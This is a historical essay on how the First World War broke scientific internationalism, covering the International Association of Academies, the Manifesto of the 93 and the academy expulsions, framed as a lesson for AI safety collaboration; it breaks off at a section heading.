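# The Collapse of Scientific Internationalism in and after the First World War, and What It Implies for AI Safety Research

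## How international science was organised before 1914

Scientific internationalism is the belief that science belongs to no nation, together with the bodies, congresses and exchanges that scientists have built on that belief. It grew in Europe and North America from about 1870 and was near its peak when the First World War began in 1914. The war cut many ties between scientists in opposing countries, and afterwards the winning side's academies kept scientists from the defeated countries out of international bodies until 1926. AI safety researchers, who try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, now work with colleagues in rival states much as chemists and astronomers did before 1914, so this history is relevant to what a war might do to their collaboration.

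The war divided the scientific world into three groups of countries. The Central Powers were Germany, Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and Bulgaria. The Allies, who fought them, included France, Britain, Belgium, Italy and, from 1917, the United States. The Neutrals included the Netherlands, Switzerland, Sweden, Denmark and Norway.

Before 1914 scientists from all three groups sat in the same bodies, and many of them thought this natural, since science rests on reason, observation and experiment, which are open to anyone of any nation or language. National interests had always worked against cooperation, as the historian Fox (2017) points out in *The dream that never dies*, and the balance between the two had shifted back and forth since the seventeenth century. After 1870 it tipped towards cooperation, partly because meteorology and geodesy (the measurement of the earth) made little sense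 unless observers everywhere pooled their readings. The Belgian lawyers Paul Otlet and Henri La Fontaine, who ran a vast card index of the world's publications in Brussels, believed that the free exchange of information would also help to keep the peace, and the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald shared that hope.

### The academies and their association

Academies were societies of scholars that elected their own members, in most countries with state backing. The Royal Society in London dated from 1660, the Académie des Sciences in Paris from 1666, and the Prussian Academy in Berlin from 1700. Academies published papers, ran long research projects and elected distinguished foreigners as corresponding members. Scholars from countries that fought each other in the war had honoured one another in this way for decades. The historian Conrad Grau counts 14 corresponding members of the Prussian Academy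 in France in July 1914, and 45 members of the French academies in Germany (*Die Preußische Akademie und die Wiederanknüpfung internationaler Wissenschaftskontakte nach 1918*). The Paris mathematician Émile Picard had belonged to the Prussian Academy since 1898, and the Göttingen mathematician Felix Klein to the Académie des Sciences since 1897.

By the 1890s specialised journals had taken over much of the academies' publishing, and organisers of science were looking for other work that academies could do. *Framing Global Mathematics* (Schappacher, 2022) traces one answer to Germany and Austria, where the academies of Göttingen, Leipzig, Munich and Vienna formed a league called the Cartel in 1893 to run joint projects such as a complete dictionary of Latin. The Berlin academy did not join until 1906. The pathologist Rudolf Virchow had argued there that scholars already organised joint projects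 well enough without a league.

Klein then suggested to Arthur Schuster, a German-born physicist at Manchester, that such a league would be worth more if it included academies from all over the world. Schuster attended the Cartel's 1897 meeting privately, and the two secretaries of the Royal Society came with him to the next. The Society also sounded out the academies in Paris and St Petersburg. To stop the Berlin academy from dropping out a second time, the other academies offered to let it lead the preparations. The Berlin academy and the Royal Society sent out the invitations together.

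The delegates founded the International Association of Academies (IAA) at Wiesbaden on 9 and 10 October 1899 and had a working constitution by the second day. Grau and Schappacher both count ten founding academies, though Schuster listed only nine as present, leaving out the one in Rome. Nine more accepted invitations to the first assembly, and five others joined between 1904 and 1913. One of those five was the British Academy, which traces its royal charter of 1902 to the delegates' discovery at Wiesbaden that no body in Britain could speak for the humanities.

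The table sorts the 24 members by the side their countries later took, following Grau.

| Side in the war | Founding academies, 1899 | Academies that joined by 1913 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Powers | Berlin, Göttingen, Leipzig, Munich, Vienna | Budapest | 6 |
| Allies | London (Royal Society), Paris (sciences), Rome, Washington | Brussels, Paris (two further academies), London (British Academy), Tokyo, Edinburgh | 10 |
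| Neutrals | none | Amsterdam, Bern, Christiania (now Oslo), Copenhagen, Madrid, Stockholm | 6 |
| Russian Empire, at war with the Central Powers until the revolutions of 1917 | St Petersburg | Helsingfors (now Helsinki) | 2 |

Half of the founders, then, sat in countries that would lose the war, and none in a country that would stay out of it.

The IAA held a general assembly every three years, in Paris (1901), London (1904), Vienna (1907), Rome (1910) and St Petersburg (1913). Each academy could send as many delegates as it liked but had one vote. The delegates met both as a whole and in two sections, one for the natural sciences and one for letters. A council with one or two members from each academy handled business between assemblies. Special committees, which could include experts from outside the academies, prepared the projects, and academies with no interest in a project took no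 part. Each academy was free to reject the assembly's resolutions.

The IAA's members approved 31 projects in five assemblies: 19 in the natural sciences, 11 in the humanities, and an edition of the works of the philosopher and mathematician Leibniz that covered both. By 1914 they had completed part of one. The low yield partly reflects how slowly academies worked (the plans included an edition of the *Mahabharata*, the Sanskrit epic), but it also means that the IAA mattered more as a meeting place and a source of official endorsement than as a producer of research.

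Leadership of the association rotated among the academies. In 1913 the St Petersburg assembly chose Berlin to host the next meeting, in 1916. That choice put the Prussian Academy in charge of the association, and it was still in charge when the war broke out.

### Treaties, unions, congresses and a catalogue

Much of the daily work of international science went on outside the IAA, where the firmest ties rested on agreements between governments. In 1875 a group of states signed a convention on the metre and set up the International Bureau of Weights and Measures at Sèvres, near Paris, to keep the standards and compare copies with them. Geodesy had a similar body, the International Geodetic Association, to which twenty-one states each paid between £40 and £300 a year by 1906. Its central bureau was part of the Royal Geodetic Institute at Potsdam, and the Prussian government paid the office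 costs. Most of the association's money went to eight observing stations, six in the northern hemisphere and two in the southern, which tracked the slow movement of the earth's pole. The pole stayed within about eight metres of its average position, and only stations far apart, working to one plan, could track it.

Scientists in a single discipline could also organise themselves without a treaty, as the American astronomer George Ellery Hale showed in the study of the sun. At his prompting, delegates of 16 scientific societies met in St Louis in 1904 and planned the International Union for Cooperation in Solar Research, which held its first regular meeting at Oxford a year later. Its members met again in Paris, on Mount Wilson in California, and in Bonn in 1913. At the Mount Wilson meeting they extended their programme to other stars. The union relied on donations, and its central bureau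 was in Schuster's laboratory at Manchester. Such a body was quick to set up, but it had nothing to keep it going if its members stopped talking to one another.

Congresses were the most common international tie. They multiplied from the 1870s on, and Fox notes that at many of them scientists worked to agree on names for plants, animals and chemical compounds or on physical units. The economists Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) report 443 large international congresses from 1900 to 1914, or about thirty a year, in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*. That figure excludes smaller workshops, on which they knew of no systematic data.

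Scientists were publishing too many papers for any reader to keep up with a whole field by browsing journals. The physicist Lord Kelvin alone published some 700. The Royal Society therefore organised the *International Catalogue of Scientific Literature*, an annual list of the world's scientific papers in seventeen branches, which appeared from 1902 until the war stopped it. Offices in the participating countries wrote a slip for each entry and sent it to a central bureau in London, where a staff of thirteen worked with nineteen expert referees. Subscriptions from the same countries paid for the London office and the printing. The national offices bore the larger cost of writing the slips, so the catalogue depended on work from all of them every year.

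### Germany's position

Germany was the most important country in this system. Its scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war, according to Iaria and colleagues, compared with 20% for Britain and 15% for France. Those shares are based on only a few dozen laureates, because the prizes began in 1901, but Germany also led in contributions to the catalogue, where the numbers are much larger. It had sent 213,545 of the roughly 504,000 slips that had reached London by the summer of 1905, or 42%. The United States, France and Britain together had sent about 183,000. The comparison is rough, because some countries delivered faster than others and each applied its own rules about what to include.

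German was also the leading language of science, followed by English and then French, and a chemist in Boston or Lyon had to read it to follow the field. Because of that dependence, the later rupture harmed the Allies as well as the Germans. Few scientists knew all three languages well. Fox judges that choosing one of them as the common language was politically impossible, and some scientists, including Ostwald, turned to invented languages such as Esperanto and its offshoot Ido.

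### Strains in peacetime

In May 1906 Schuster gave a public lecture in London on the state of international science, which Schappacher quotes at length. Schuster was an enthusiast who had helped create the IAA, so his complaints carry some weight.

Several of them involved money and governments. Most academies depended on their governments, and Schappacher makes an exception only for the Royal Society, a private body that answered to itself. Joint projects also depended on governments, whose support was uneven. In 1887, astronomers in Paris had planned a photographic map of the sky. Each of the four French observatories had received £25,700 from the state for it, while the Australian ones were falling behind for lack of funds. Even small changes could be difficult. French and German weather stations took their morning readings at practically the same moment, and British stations took theirs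 an hour later. Continental meteorologists wanted Britain to change, but the chief obstacle was the Post Office, which charged an extra shilling for any telegram before eight o'clock.

National pride was harder to deal with. Every joint project needed a central office, and the country that hosted it gained prestige. Organisers tried to placate the other countries by choosing the president, director and secretary from different nations, which Schuster thought helped to keep the peace but sometimes reduced efficiency. Germany tended to get the offices because they were attached to existing institutes, and its institutes were the best equipped.

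Earthquake research shows how badly international cooperation could go. In 1895 Ernst von Rebeur-Paschwitz, a seismologist at Strassburg, proposed a worldwide network of stations, and British researchers backed him. He died soon afterwards, and the British built their own network of about forty stations. In 1903 the German government called a conference that drew up a rival scheme, an international association of states with its central bureau at Strassburg. The next year the IAA appointed a committee under Schuster, and the seismologists unanimously accepted the changes it proposed. Italy and the United States then joined. Britain set conditions for joining, one of which was that France join at the same time, and in 1906 the association still had no president because its members were waiting for Britain to decide. Schuster did not say why France held back, but the choice of Strassburg, which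 Germany had annexed from France after the war of 1870–71, very probably played a part.

Inside the IAA, the German-speaking academies formed something close to a bloc. They agreed among themselves on their policy towards the association, and in one case they agreed to hold back. When Heidelberg's new academy joined the Cartel in 1911, the members decided that none of them would propose it for the IAA under the conditions of the time. Grau reads the decision as evidence of how closely they coordinated. Academies elsewhere almost certainly noticed that four of the IAA's founding members were German and a fifth was the Vienna academy.

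Prejudice about national styles of thought was also common, even in mathematics. In 1884 the French mathematician Charles Hermite praised the results of a Swedish colleague, Gösta Mittag-Leffler, but complained that he had presented them in the German manner, starting from abstract concepts and descending to the facts, an approach Hermite considered foreign to the French mind. Picard, Hermite's son-in-law, agreed with him at the time. Schappacher finds essentially the same argument in an anti-German pamphlet Picard wrote during the war.

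Schuster also knew of a scientific exchange that war had already interrupted. The director of India's observatories was trying to forecast the monsoon and had found that low air pressure over Siberia in March tended to precede a dry August in India. He arranged for six Siberian stations to telegraph their readings to him, but the reports stopped during what Schuster called the late war, evidently the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, in which Britain was not a party. Schuster hoped that the exchange would now resume, and he ended his lecture by suggesting that scientists might one day have to keep the peace where diplomats had failed. He proposed no arrangement for what should happen if war disrupted scientific cooperation. Neither his summary of the IAA's constitution nor Grau's account of its work mentions a provision for war between members, and the members' failure in 1914 to agree on who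 should run the association suggests that none existed.

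## The German scholars' manifesto of October 1914 and the replies to it

On 1 August 1914 *The Times* printed a letter from British scholars who wanted their country to stay out of the coming war. The Cambridge physicist J. J. Thomson was the first signatory. The historian Roy MacLeod, in *Der wissenschaftliche Internationalismus in der Krise*, quotes the letter's argument that Germany led the way in art and science, and that fighting a nation so closely related to their own would be a sin against civilisation. Three days later the German army invaded neutral Belgium, and Britain declared war. Over the next weeks German troops killed more than 5,000 Belgian civilians, many of them in mass executions. On the night of 25 August they began to burn the university city of Louvain, and the fire destroyed its library and well over 200,000 books.

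Some French scholars were calling the Germans barbarians before most of this had happened. On 8 August the philosopher Henri Bergson told the French academy he presided over that civilisation was fighting barbarism. *Making Sense of the War (Germany)*, by the historian Jürgen von Ungern-Sternberg (2014), describes how German professors and artists soon began defending their country in neutral states with private letters, pamphlets and collective declarations. Historians at Bonn published a declaration on 1 September, and 53 British intellectuals published theirs on 18 September. On 4 October, 93 German scholars and artists published an appeal, "To the Civilized World", which soon became known as the Manifesto of the 93. It appeared in at least ten languages.

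### The six denials

Six paragraphs of the manifesto opened with the words "It is not true". In the first, the signatories denied that Germany had caused the war and said that neither the people, the government nor the Kaiser had wanted it. Historians still disagree about how to divide the responsibility, but few would now clear Germany of it. The German government had promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support in early July and declared war on Russia and France in the first days of August.

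The manifesto then denied that Germany had wrongfully violated Belgian neutrality. It claimed that France and Britain had been about to march into Belgium themselves, and that Belgium had agreed to it. This was false. British and Belgian officers had discussed before the war what to do if Germany invaded, but Belgium had given nobody permission to enter. On 4 August the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had already told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that the invasion broke international law and that Germany would try to make good the wrong.

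According to the third denial, German soldiers had not harmed the life or property of a single Belgian except in desperate self-defence. The signatories accused Belgian civilians of ambushing troops, mutilating the wounded and murdering doctors. Historians have found no organised civilian resistance of this kind, though many German soldiers sincerely believed in it. Wolfgang Mommsen's *Wissenschaft, Krieg und die Berliner Akademie der Wissenschaften* attributes part of the violence to friendly fire. Nervous units came under fire from their own side, blamed the inhabitants and took revenge.

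That is probably also how the burning of Louvain began. The manifesto said that inhabitants had treacherously attacked the troops, who reluctantly set fire to part of the city as a punishment. It correctly added that most of Louvain, including its famous town hall, was still standing, but it did not mention that the library had burned.

The signatories also denied that German warfare disregarded international law. Germany had signed the Hague Convention of 1907, which banned collective punishment, but its army had shot hostages and burned towns in reprisal. The signatories answered the charge mainly by accusing the Allies. They wrote of Russian troops butchering women and children in the east, and Russian soldiers did kill civilians in East Prussia that summer. They also reproached the Allies for using Asian and African soldiers against white ones.

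In the sixth denial, the signatories rejected Allied writers' claim that they were fighting German militarism and not German culture. They argued that German culture would have perished long ago without militarism, and that the army and the people were one. This was a matter of opinion, so no later research could refute it, but it probably did German scholars more harm than the false statements about Belgium, because it tied them to whatever the army did next.

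### Who wrote it and who signed

The playwright Ludwig Fulda wrote the first draft. According to Tel Aviv University's *Aufruf an die Kulturwelt*, which follows a 1996 book on the manifesto by Jürgen and Wolfgang von Ungern-Sternberg, the writer Hermann Sudermann reworked it, and the two men finished it with Georg Reicke, a Berlin politician. The classical scholar Ulrich von Wilamowitz-Moellendorff took part from an early stage, according to Mommsen, but he was not the author, though some accounts name him as such, including the abstract to an English translation, *The Manifesto of the Ninety-Three*. The confusion probably arose because he wrote the university teachers' declaration that followed twelve days later.

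A government office was behind the manifesto, though readers abroad took it for a spontaneous outburst. Captain Heinrich Löhlein, who handled propaganda for the German navy, was one of its main instigators, and his news bureau sponsored it. Matthias Erzberger, a politician in charge of propaganda in neutral countries, was also involved. Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks the sponsorship matters little, because the three men who wrote the manifesto strongly believed what it said. They were not extreme nationalists. All three belonged to the Goethebund, a league that had fought censorship in Germany before the war, and Fulda held the French Legion of Honour for his translations of French literature.

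The organisers wanted famous names fast and asked for many of them by telegram or telephone, so it is uncertain how much each man had read. For the physicist Max Planck, Hoffmann's *Das Verhältnis der Akademie zu Republik und Diktatur* lists three possibilities: he signed in full knowledge of the text, he agreed by telephone, or somebody added his name without his doing anything. Hoffmann considers the question irrelevant, because the manifesto suited Planck's patriotism at the time and the state would hardly have tolerated open criticism from such a senior official. Several other signatories said after the war that they had not seen the text before they signed. Mommsen also writes that Albert Einstein's name went on the list without his consent, but the published list does not include Einstein.

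Most of the 93 were not scientists. In a later essay MacLeod counts 17 artists, 12 theologians and 9 poets among them, and in his earlier work he counts 22 scientists and physicians. But these 22 were eminent. Eight had already won a Nobel Prize, including Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays, and Paul Ehrlich, who found the first effective drug against syphilis. Four more would win one later: Planck and the chemists Fritz Haber, Walther Nernst and Richard Willstätter. The Max Planck Society's *War-crazed scientists. An appeal to the cultural world* names five signatories with ties to the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, Germany's new organisation for research institutes, including Planck, Haber and Willstätter.

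Wilhelm Ostwald and Felix Klein, who had both promoted scientific internationalism before the war, signed as well.

The Prussian Academy had stayed out of the quarrel as an institution. On 18 August the zoologist Ernst Haeckel asked it to support a declaration against England that he had written with the philosopher Rudolf Eucken. Two of the academy's secretaries, Hermann Diels and the anatomist Wilhelm Waldeyer, refused and replied that members who wished to support such declarations should do so personally. After consulting the other German academies, Diels confirmed in September that there would be no official or semi-official participation. Waldeyer then signed the manifesto as an individual, as did many of his colleagues. MacLeod counts 33 signatories who were or later became members of the academy. Mommsen, who also includes corresponding members, counts 43.

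The *Declaration of University Teachers of the German Empire*, written by Wilamowitz, appeared on 16 October. About 3,000 university teachers endorsed it, a large share of the profession. They were responding to the British claim that humane German scholarship was separate from Prussian militarism, and they declared their solidarity with the army. Von Ungern-Sternberg reads the declarations of that autumn as parts of a "polemical conversation", in which each side was responding to what the other had just said. In Germany the declaration made sense as a refusal to accept praise at the army's expense, but hardly anyone abroad could have read it that way.

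### The British and French replies

The chemist William Ramsay had admired German chemistry and often held up its methods as a model to his British colleagues, but on 8 October he attacked German science in *Nature*. He wrote that German ideals were far removed from those of a true man of science, and he belittled what German researchers had achieved. Few British scientists went that far. The article appeared only four days after the manifesto, so his hostility probably owed more to the invasion than to the manifesto.

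A more representative answer appeared in *The Times* on 21 October under the heading "Reply to German Professors". Some 120 British scholars said they deeply admired German scholarship and recalled their ties of comradeship and affection with German colleagues. They blamed a military system and its dreams of conquest for making Germany the common enemy of Europe. In effect, they still distinguished between scholars and soldiers, as the German university teachers had refused to do five days earlier. A translation of the letter circulated widely in Germany.

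The Royal Society expelled no one. It kept four signatories (Klein, Ehrlich and the chemists Adolf von Baeyer and Emil Fischer) on its list of foreign members, together with 13 other Germans, and was willing to publish obituaries of Ehrlich and Baeyer. The chemist Henry Armstrong held Arthur Schuster's German birth against him, and Schuster, by now the society's secretary, kept his post only because leading members of the council defended him. The academy in Göttingen, Klein's home, expelled Schuster.

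French scholars reacted more sharply, as was to be expected with German troops on French soil. In December 1914 the mathematician Paul Appell, president of the Académie des Sciences, published a statement on the academy's behalf accusing Germany of "learned barbarism". The five academies of the Institut de France, of which the Académie des Sciences is one, then began to expel Germans. By MacLeod's count, they removed 17 of their 35 German corresponding members during 1914 and 1915.

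The Académie des Sciences voted twice in secret session. On 15 March 1915 it approved, by 22 to 15, the principle of expelling anyone who had signed the manifesto. It then voted 19 to 4 to expel the four men concerned: Baeyer, Fischer, Klein and Waldeyer. MacLeod dates the second vote to 25 March in his main text but to 22 March in a note based on the academy's minutes. The note is almost certainly right, because 22 March was a Monday and the academy met on Mondays. Fourteen fewer members voted the second time, so most of the opponents probably abstained or stayed away.

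The debate had been long. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Kahane's *La science dans la guerre et la guerre dans la science* (2014) names five members who opposed expulsion or had doubts about it: the bacteriologist Émile Roux, the physicist Gabriel Lippmann, the naturalist Louis Bouvier, the mathematician Gaston Darboux and Appell himself, who had made a fierce statement three months before. Darboux asked how the academy could be sure that the men named under the manifesto had really signed it, a reasonable question given how the organisers had collected the names. Émile Picard and the chemist Charles Moureu argued for expulsion, and both later worked to keep Germans out of international science.

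The Académie des Inscriptions et Belles-Lettres, the French academy for history and philology, expelled Wilamowitz at the end of May 1915. Mommsen reports that the French president had asked for the expulsion. Seven French scholars resigned from the Prussian Academy during 1915 and 1916.

In March 1915 the historians Eduard Meyer and Dietrich Schäfer, with Wilamowitz, demanded that the Prussian Academy in Berlin expel its French corresponding members. Planck and the Egyptologist Adolf Erman resisted, and put a motion on relations with enemy academies to the full session of 22 July. Planck's handwritten reasons for the motion, dated 16 July, survive in the academy's archive (Planck 1915, *M. Plancks Begründung des von ihm und A. Erman eingereichten Antrags*). After months of heated debate, a very narrow majority agreed to put off all such measures until after the war, and the league of German-speaking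 academies did the same. Opponents of expulsion had lost in Paris four months earlier. Ramsay's membership remained in dispute until his death in 1916.

### Dissent and retraction

Only one organised protest against the manifesto came from German scholars. The Berlin physiologist Georg Friedrich Nicolai wrote a *Manifesto to the Europeans* with Einstein and the astronomer Wilhelm Foerster, who had signed the Manifesto of the 93 and quickly regretted it. They complained that scientists and artists had spoken almost only in favour of the fighting. They predicted that the war would probably have no victor, and argued that educated people in all countries should use their influence to stop the peace terms from causing further wars. As a start, they called for a union of people who cared about Europe as a whole.

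Nicolai circulated the text among a large number of professors. Several expressed sympathy, but only one other person would sign, a philosophy graduate named Otto Buek. With only four signatures, against 93 on the scholars' manifesto, the group did not release it. The *Manifesto to the Europeans* first appeared in 1917, in the introduction to a book by Nicolai, according to the *Collected Papers of Albert Einstein*. By then the army had transferred Nicolai to a remote garrison and demoted him. In April 1917 Einstein wrote to the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz that only very independent characters could resist the pressure of prevailing opinion, and that the Prussian Academy seemed to have none. This was a little unfair to Planck and Erman, who had privately resisted that pressure over the expulsions.

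Lorentz, as a citizen of a neutral country, could write to both sides, and he pressed Planck to explain himself. Planck replied on 27 February 1916 in an open letter, which Lorentz sent on to physicists abroad. Planck conceded that the manifesto had given people mistaken ideas of what its signatories thought. He wrote that some parts of intellectual and moral life lay beyond the struggles of nations, and that a scholar could love his country and still respect citizens of an enemy state. This was a retreat from the manifesto's tone toward foreigners, but Planck did not withdraw his signature. He also stood by the manifesto's sixth denial, repeating that the cause of German scholars and artists was inseparable from that of the army. MacLeod calls the letter poor comfort for colleagues at war.

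Most of the retractions came after Germany's defeat. Hans Wehberg, a pacifist and international lawyer, wrote to the surviving signatories to ask what they now thought, and newspapers reported the results differently. In the best-known version, published in *The New York Times* in March 1921, 60 of 76 survivors expressed some degree of regret and 16 stood by the text. *Tragic Mistake*, a Utah newspaper report on the same survey, lists 78 survivors, of whom 39 had expressed regret and 16 still defended the manifesto. *"Kultur" Manifesto*, in New Zealand's newspaper archive Papers Past, carries a Berlin cable of November 1920 that reports 18 signatories dead and 48 recanting.

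Exactly 60 survivors were not among the 16 defenders, so the famous figure of 60 may include people who gave an evasive answer or none. The safest reading is that at least half of the survivors regretted signing and about a fifth did not. Many explained that they had believed the text in 1914 and had since learned that the army had committed several of the acts they had denied. None of them had been able to check what happened in Louvain, though they had vouched for the manifesto's account of it with their names and honour.

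### How 93 signatures came to stand for a profession

The signatories opened by calling themselves representatives of German scholarship and art. No academy or university had appointed them, but foreign readers had little reason to doubt the description, because the signatories included the best-known scientists in Germany, many of them foreign members of the academies whose members were now reading it. The Prussian Academy had decided to stay out, but that decision was internal and could not correct the impression.

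After the university teachers' declaration, German scholars could no longer be defended on the grounds that 93 people could not speak for thousands. Opponents of the manifesto were not heard abroad, because Nicolai's text stayed unpublished for three years and Planck's letter was guarded. Some signatories made things worse. The physicist Philipp Lenard, who held a medal from the Royal Society, called for the destruction of London as the world's headquarters of hypocrisy. In 1915 reports reached London that Ostwald had said in a lecture that the French and British were fifty years behind Germany in cultural development, and that a German victory would bring them up to its level.

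French and American scholars meanwhile began to attribute German behaviour to the nature of German science. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1915 that German researchers worked hard because they were patriots, and that they put their country above science. Michael Pupin, a physicist at Columbia University, wrote in 1917 that Allied science was radically different from Teutonic science. On this view, German scholars were at fault whether or not they had signed the manifesto.

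In the United States, which entered the war in April 1917, the chemist Russell Chittenden and the astronomer W. W. Campbell gave a more practical reason against cooperation. They argued that German professors were government appointees, so cooperating with them meant cooperating with the German government. This applied to Einstein as much as to Lenard, whatever their own opinions. George Ellery Hale, who had built up the international union for solar research, was also angry about the manifesto, but in September 1917 the reasons he gave against an early return to friendly relations were German scientists' part in gas warfare and their support for submarine attacks. He still opposed humiliating them by striking their names from the American academy's list of members.

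The Belgian academy's conduct shows how far opinion had moved by the end of the war. During the occupation, the German army turned the academy's building into a hospital, and the members put off any decision about their German colleagues. In February 1919 they voted unanimously to expel all eleven German members, including Baeyer, who had died in 1917, although only five of the eleven had signed the manifesto. They expelled no Austrians or Hungarians.

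### Cause or justification

Historians differ on how much the manifesto contributed to the boycott that followed the war. MacLeod gives it the most weight. He writes that scholars often cite it as a "tipping point", after which Allied and American scientists saw no alternative to all-out war against the Central Powers, and he finds that it united Allied scientists who had not previously agreed. Kahane gives it an indirect role. He thinks the Paris expulsions it provoked did more than the text itself to prepare people for the larger decisions of 1918 and 1919.

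Von Ungern-Sternberg spreads the responsibility more widely. He argues that the whole "polemical conversation" of declarations, and the bitterness it left in Germany, had a disastrous effect on later events. *Le Manifeste des 93* (Chagnon, 2012) also places the manifesto in a wider context, the mobilisation of the French and German academies in 1914 and 1915. This mobilisation had begun by 3 August 1914, the day Germany declared war on France, when the Académie des Sciences set up six commissions on military uses of science.

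The manifesto clearly caused the Paris expulsions of 1915. The academy expelled only members on a list of signatories, so in 1919 it still had ten German and two Austrian foreign members, and the American journal *Science* praised it for this. But the Royal Society had received the same text, from largely the same men, and expelled nobody. Paris and London responded differently mainly because France had been invaded, which French and Belgian scholars would have resented with or without a manifesto.

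The manifesto explains the post-war boycott much less well. The Allied academies' later exclusion rule for international science applied to countries, so it covered Hungarians, Bulgarians and Turks, who had played no part in the manifesto, and Germans such as Einstein who had opposed it. The academies could have punished signatories individually, as Paris had done, but they chose a broader rule. Wehberg's survey supports the same conclusion. By early 1921 anyone who read the newspapers could know that many signatories had recanted, yet the exclusion lasted another five years. Picard and others already wanted to keep Germany out, and for them the manifesto was mainly a very convenient justification, since Germans had written and signed it themselves. It probably had more influence on moderates in Britain and the United States, who had admired German science and found it hard to defend their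 German colleagues after reading it.

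## Which scientific ties broke and which survived, 1914–1918

Most ties between scientists on opposite sides broke in August and September 1914, before the manifesto appeared. Governments broke them by closing borders, cutting cables and opening letters, and scientists later broke some of the rest by refusing to deal with one another. The ties that lasted until 1918 mostly ran through a neutral country or had never needed much contact.

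### The association of academies

The IAA had no permanent office, so the war left it in the hands of the Prussian Academy in Berlin, an enemy institution for the academies in Paris and London. Berlin asked the Dutch academy in Amsterdam to take over, on condition that Berlin regain control at the first general assembly after the war.

MacLeod and Grau give conflicting accounts of the reply. MacLeod writes that the British welcomed the idea and the French opposed it. According to Grau, France and Britain both refused in 1914, while Russia agreed. The British may have been willing at first and then sided with France, but on either account French opposition was enough to defeat the plan. Berlin's condition probably made the plan harder to accept, since an academy that agreed to the condition would also have accepted Berlin's right to lead.

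The Dutch had already tried to bring the association to their country before the war. Somsen's *Committing to internationalism* traces the attempt to Pieter Eijkman, a wealthy physician who campaigned from 1905 to 1912 to make The Hague a world capital for international bodies. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie declined to fund the plan once he learned that the Dutch government had not officially backed it. Eijkman persuaded the Dutch academy to ask for the IAA's headquarters at the St Petersburg assembly of 1913, but the bid failed. If it had succeeded, the association's office would have been on neutral ground when the war began, and nobody would have needed French consent to move it there. Even then, it is hard to imagine French delegates sitting down with German ones in 1915.

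Nobody dissolved the IAA, but its assembly due in Berlin in 1916 did not take place, and its joint projects stopped or passed to single academies, as the Leibniz edition eventually did. The Royal Society's *International Association of Academies Committee* lists no meetings between 14 April 1910 and 20 June 1919. More than four years of that gap came before the war, so the society's committee had not been busy with the association in peacetime either. The German academies continued to treat the IAA as still in existence, and this later put them at odds with the Allied academies, which were planning a replacement.

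### Congresses and the catalogue

Congresses stopped almost completely. Iaria and colleagues found that about thirty large international congresses took place each year before the war, but only seven in total from 1915 to 1918. Few scientists could travel, many were in uniform, and those who could still reach a neutral city might have met scientists from enemy countries there. The mathematicians had planned to hold their 1916 congress in Stockholm, but it did not take place, even though Sweden stayed neutral throughout the war. Schappacher notes that only the two world wars have interrupted their series of congresses.

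The British Association for the Advancement of Science was just beginning its large annual meeting in Australia, with several Germans among its guests, when Britain declared war. The historian Heather Ellis describes members torn between their old internationalism and a newer loyalty to the British Empire. The association had held all its overseas meetings since 1884 in the empire's dominions. The meeting went ahead, but two of the German guests, the ethnologist Fritz Graebner and the physicist Peter Pringsheim, spent the war in Australian internment camps.

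The *International Catalogue of Scientific Literature* lasted slightly longer. The war separated its central bureau in London from Germany, its largest contributor. The Smithsonian Institution in Washington ran the American office, and its annual report for the year to June 1915 still included an appendix on the catalogue (Smithsonian Institution, 1916). The last volumes the London staff finished covered the papers of 1914. Printing costs had risen sharply, and several countries had stopped paying. Losing contributors also harms an index more than a journal, because researchers use an index to find out what has already been done, and one that omits the leading scientific country is of little use for that.

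### Letters and journals

Early on 5 August 1914, within hours of Britain's declaration of war, a British ship cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables. The Royal Navy then began to stop ships bound for German ports, including neutral ships, and its blockade held up scientific journals and private letters along with other cargo. The historian Matthew Stanley gives an example in *Einstein and the Devastating Effects of WWI on Science*, Literary Hub's extract from his book *Einstein's War*. British astronomers noticed that the latest issue anyone had of the *Astronomische Nachrichten*, the main German astronomy journal, was dated 22 July. Later issues existed but were not reaching Britain.

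Scientists in the United States, which was neutral until April 1917, felt the effects almost at once. Jacques Loeb, a German-born physiologist at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, wrote on 31 August 1914 that all scientific work and publication abroad had stopped, even in England. In the letter, which Fangerau quotes in *Biology and war*, Loeb also feared that three of his papers, then being printed in Germany, would never appear. He was exaggerating, though he could not have known it in the first month of the war. German journals kept publishing, and many issues eventually reached Allied libraries, often very late.

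Letters could still cross the lines if a friend in a neutral country forwarded them. They were slow, and because censors on both sides read the mail, writers had to consider how each sentence would look to an official. Other correspondence ended when a neutral country entered the war. In early 1915 Albert Einstein was corresponding from Berlin with the Italian mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita, who had found a flaw in a central proof of Einstein's unfinished theory of gravitation. The exchange ended when Italy joined the Allies that May.

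Laws against trading with the enemy went further than the blockade because they applied to scientists in their own countries. Britain passed such a law in September 1914 and the United States in October 1917. Both made it an offence to do business with anyone in enemy territory without a licence, even to pay for a journal. They defined an enemy chiefly by where a person lived or did business, not by nationality.

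This definition helps to explain a dispute at the *Journal of Experimental Zoology*, where Loeb was an editor. In 1917 its publisher, the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia, refused a paper that had received very favourable reviews. The author, J. Seiler, worked at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Biology in Berlin, and the publisher did not want to print work by enemy aliens. Fangerau objects that Seiler was Swiss, but the American law, three weeks old when Loeb wrote to protest, counted anyone living in Germany as an enemy regardless of nationality. The institute may have been applying the law cautiously, although printing a zoology paper would hardly count as trade. Loeb called it incomprehensible that politics should affect the publication of "abstract science", and he wanted the editors to insist on publishing the paper.

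Some publishers restricted their readers as well as their authors. In May 1918 Maude Abbott, a Canadian pathologist, published a special war bulletin on trench foot, gas injuries, tetanus and other wartime conditions. According to the International Academy of Pathology's *The Impact of World War I*, it went only to Allied and neutral countries. A reader in Zurich could presumably have posted a copy to Berlin, so the restriction probably mattered more as a gesture than as a way of keeping secrets.

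### Scientists in war work

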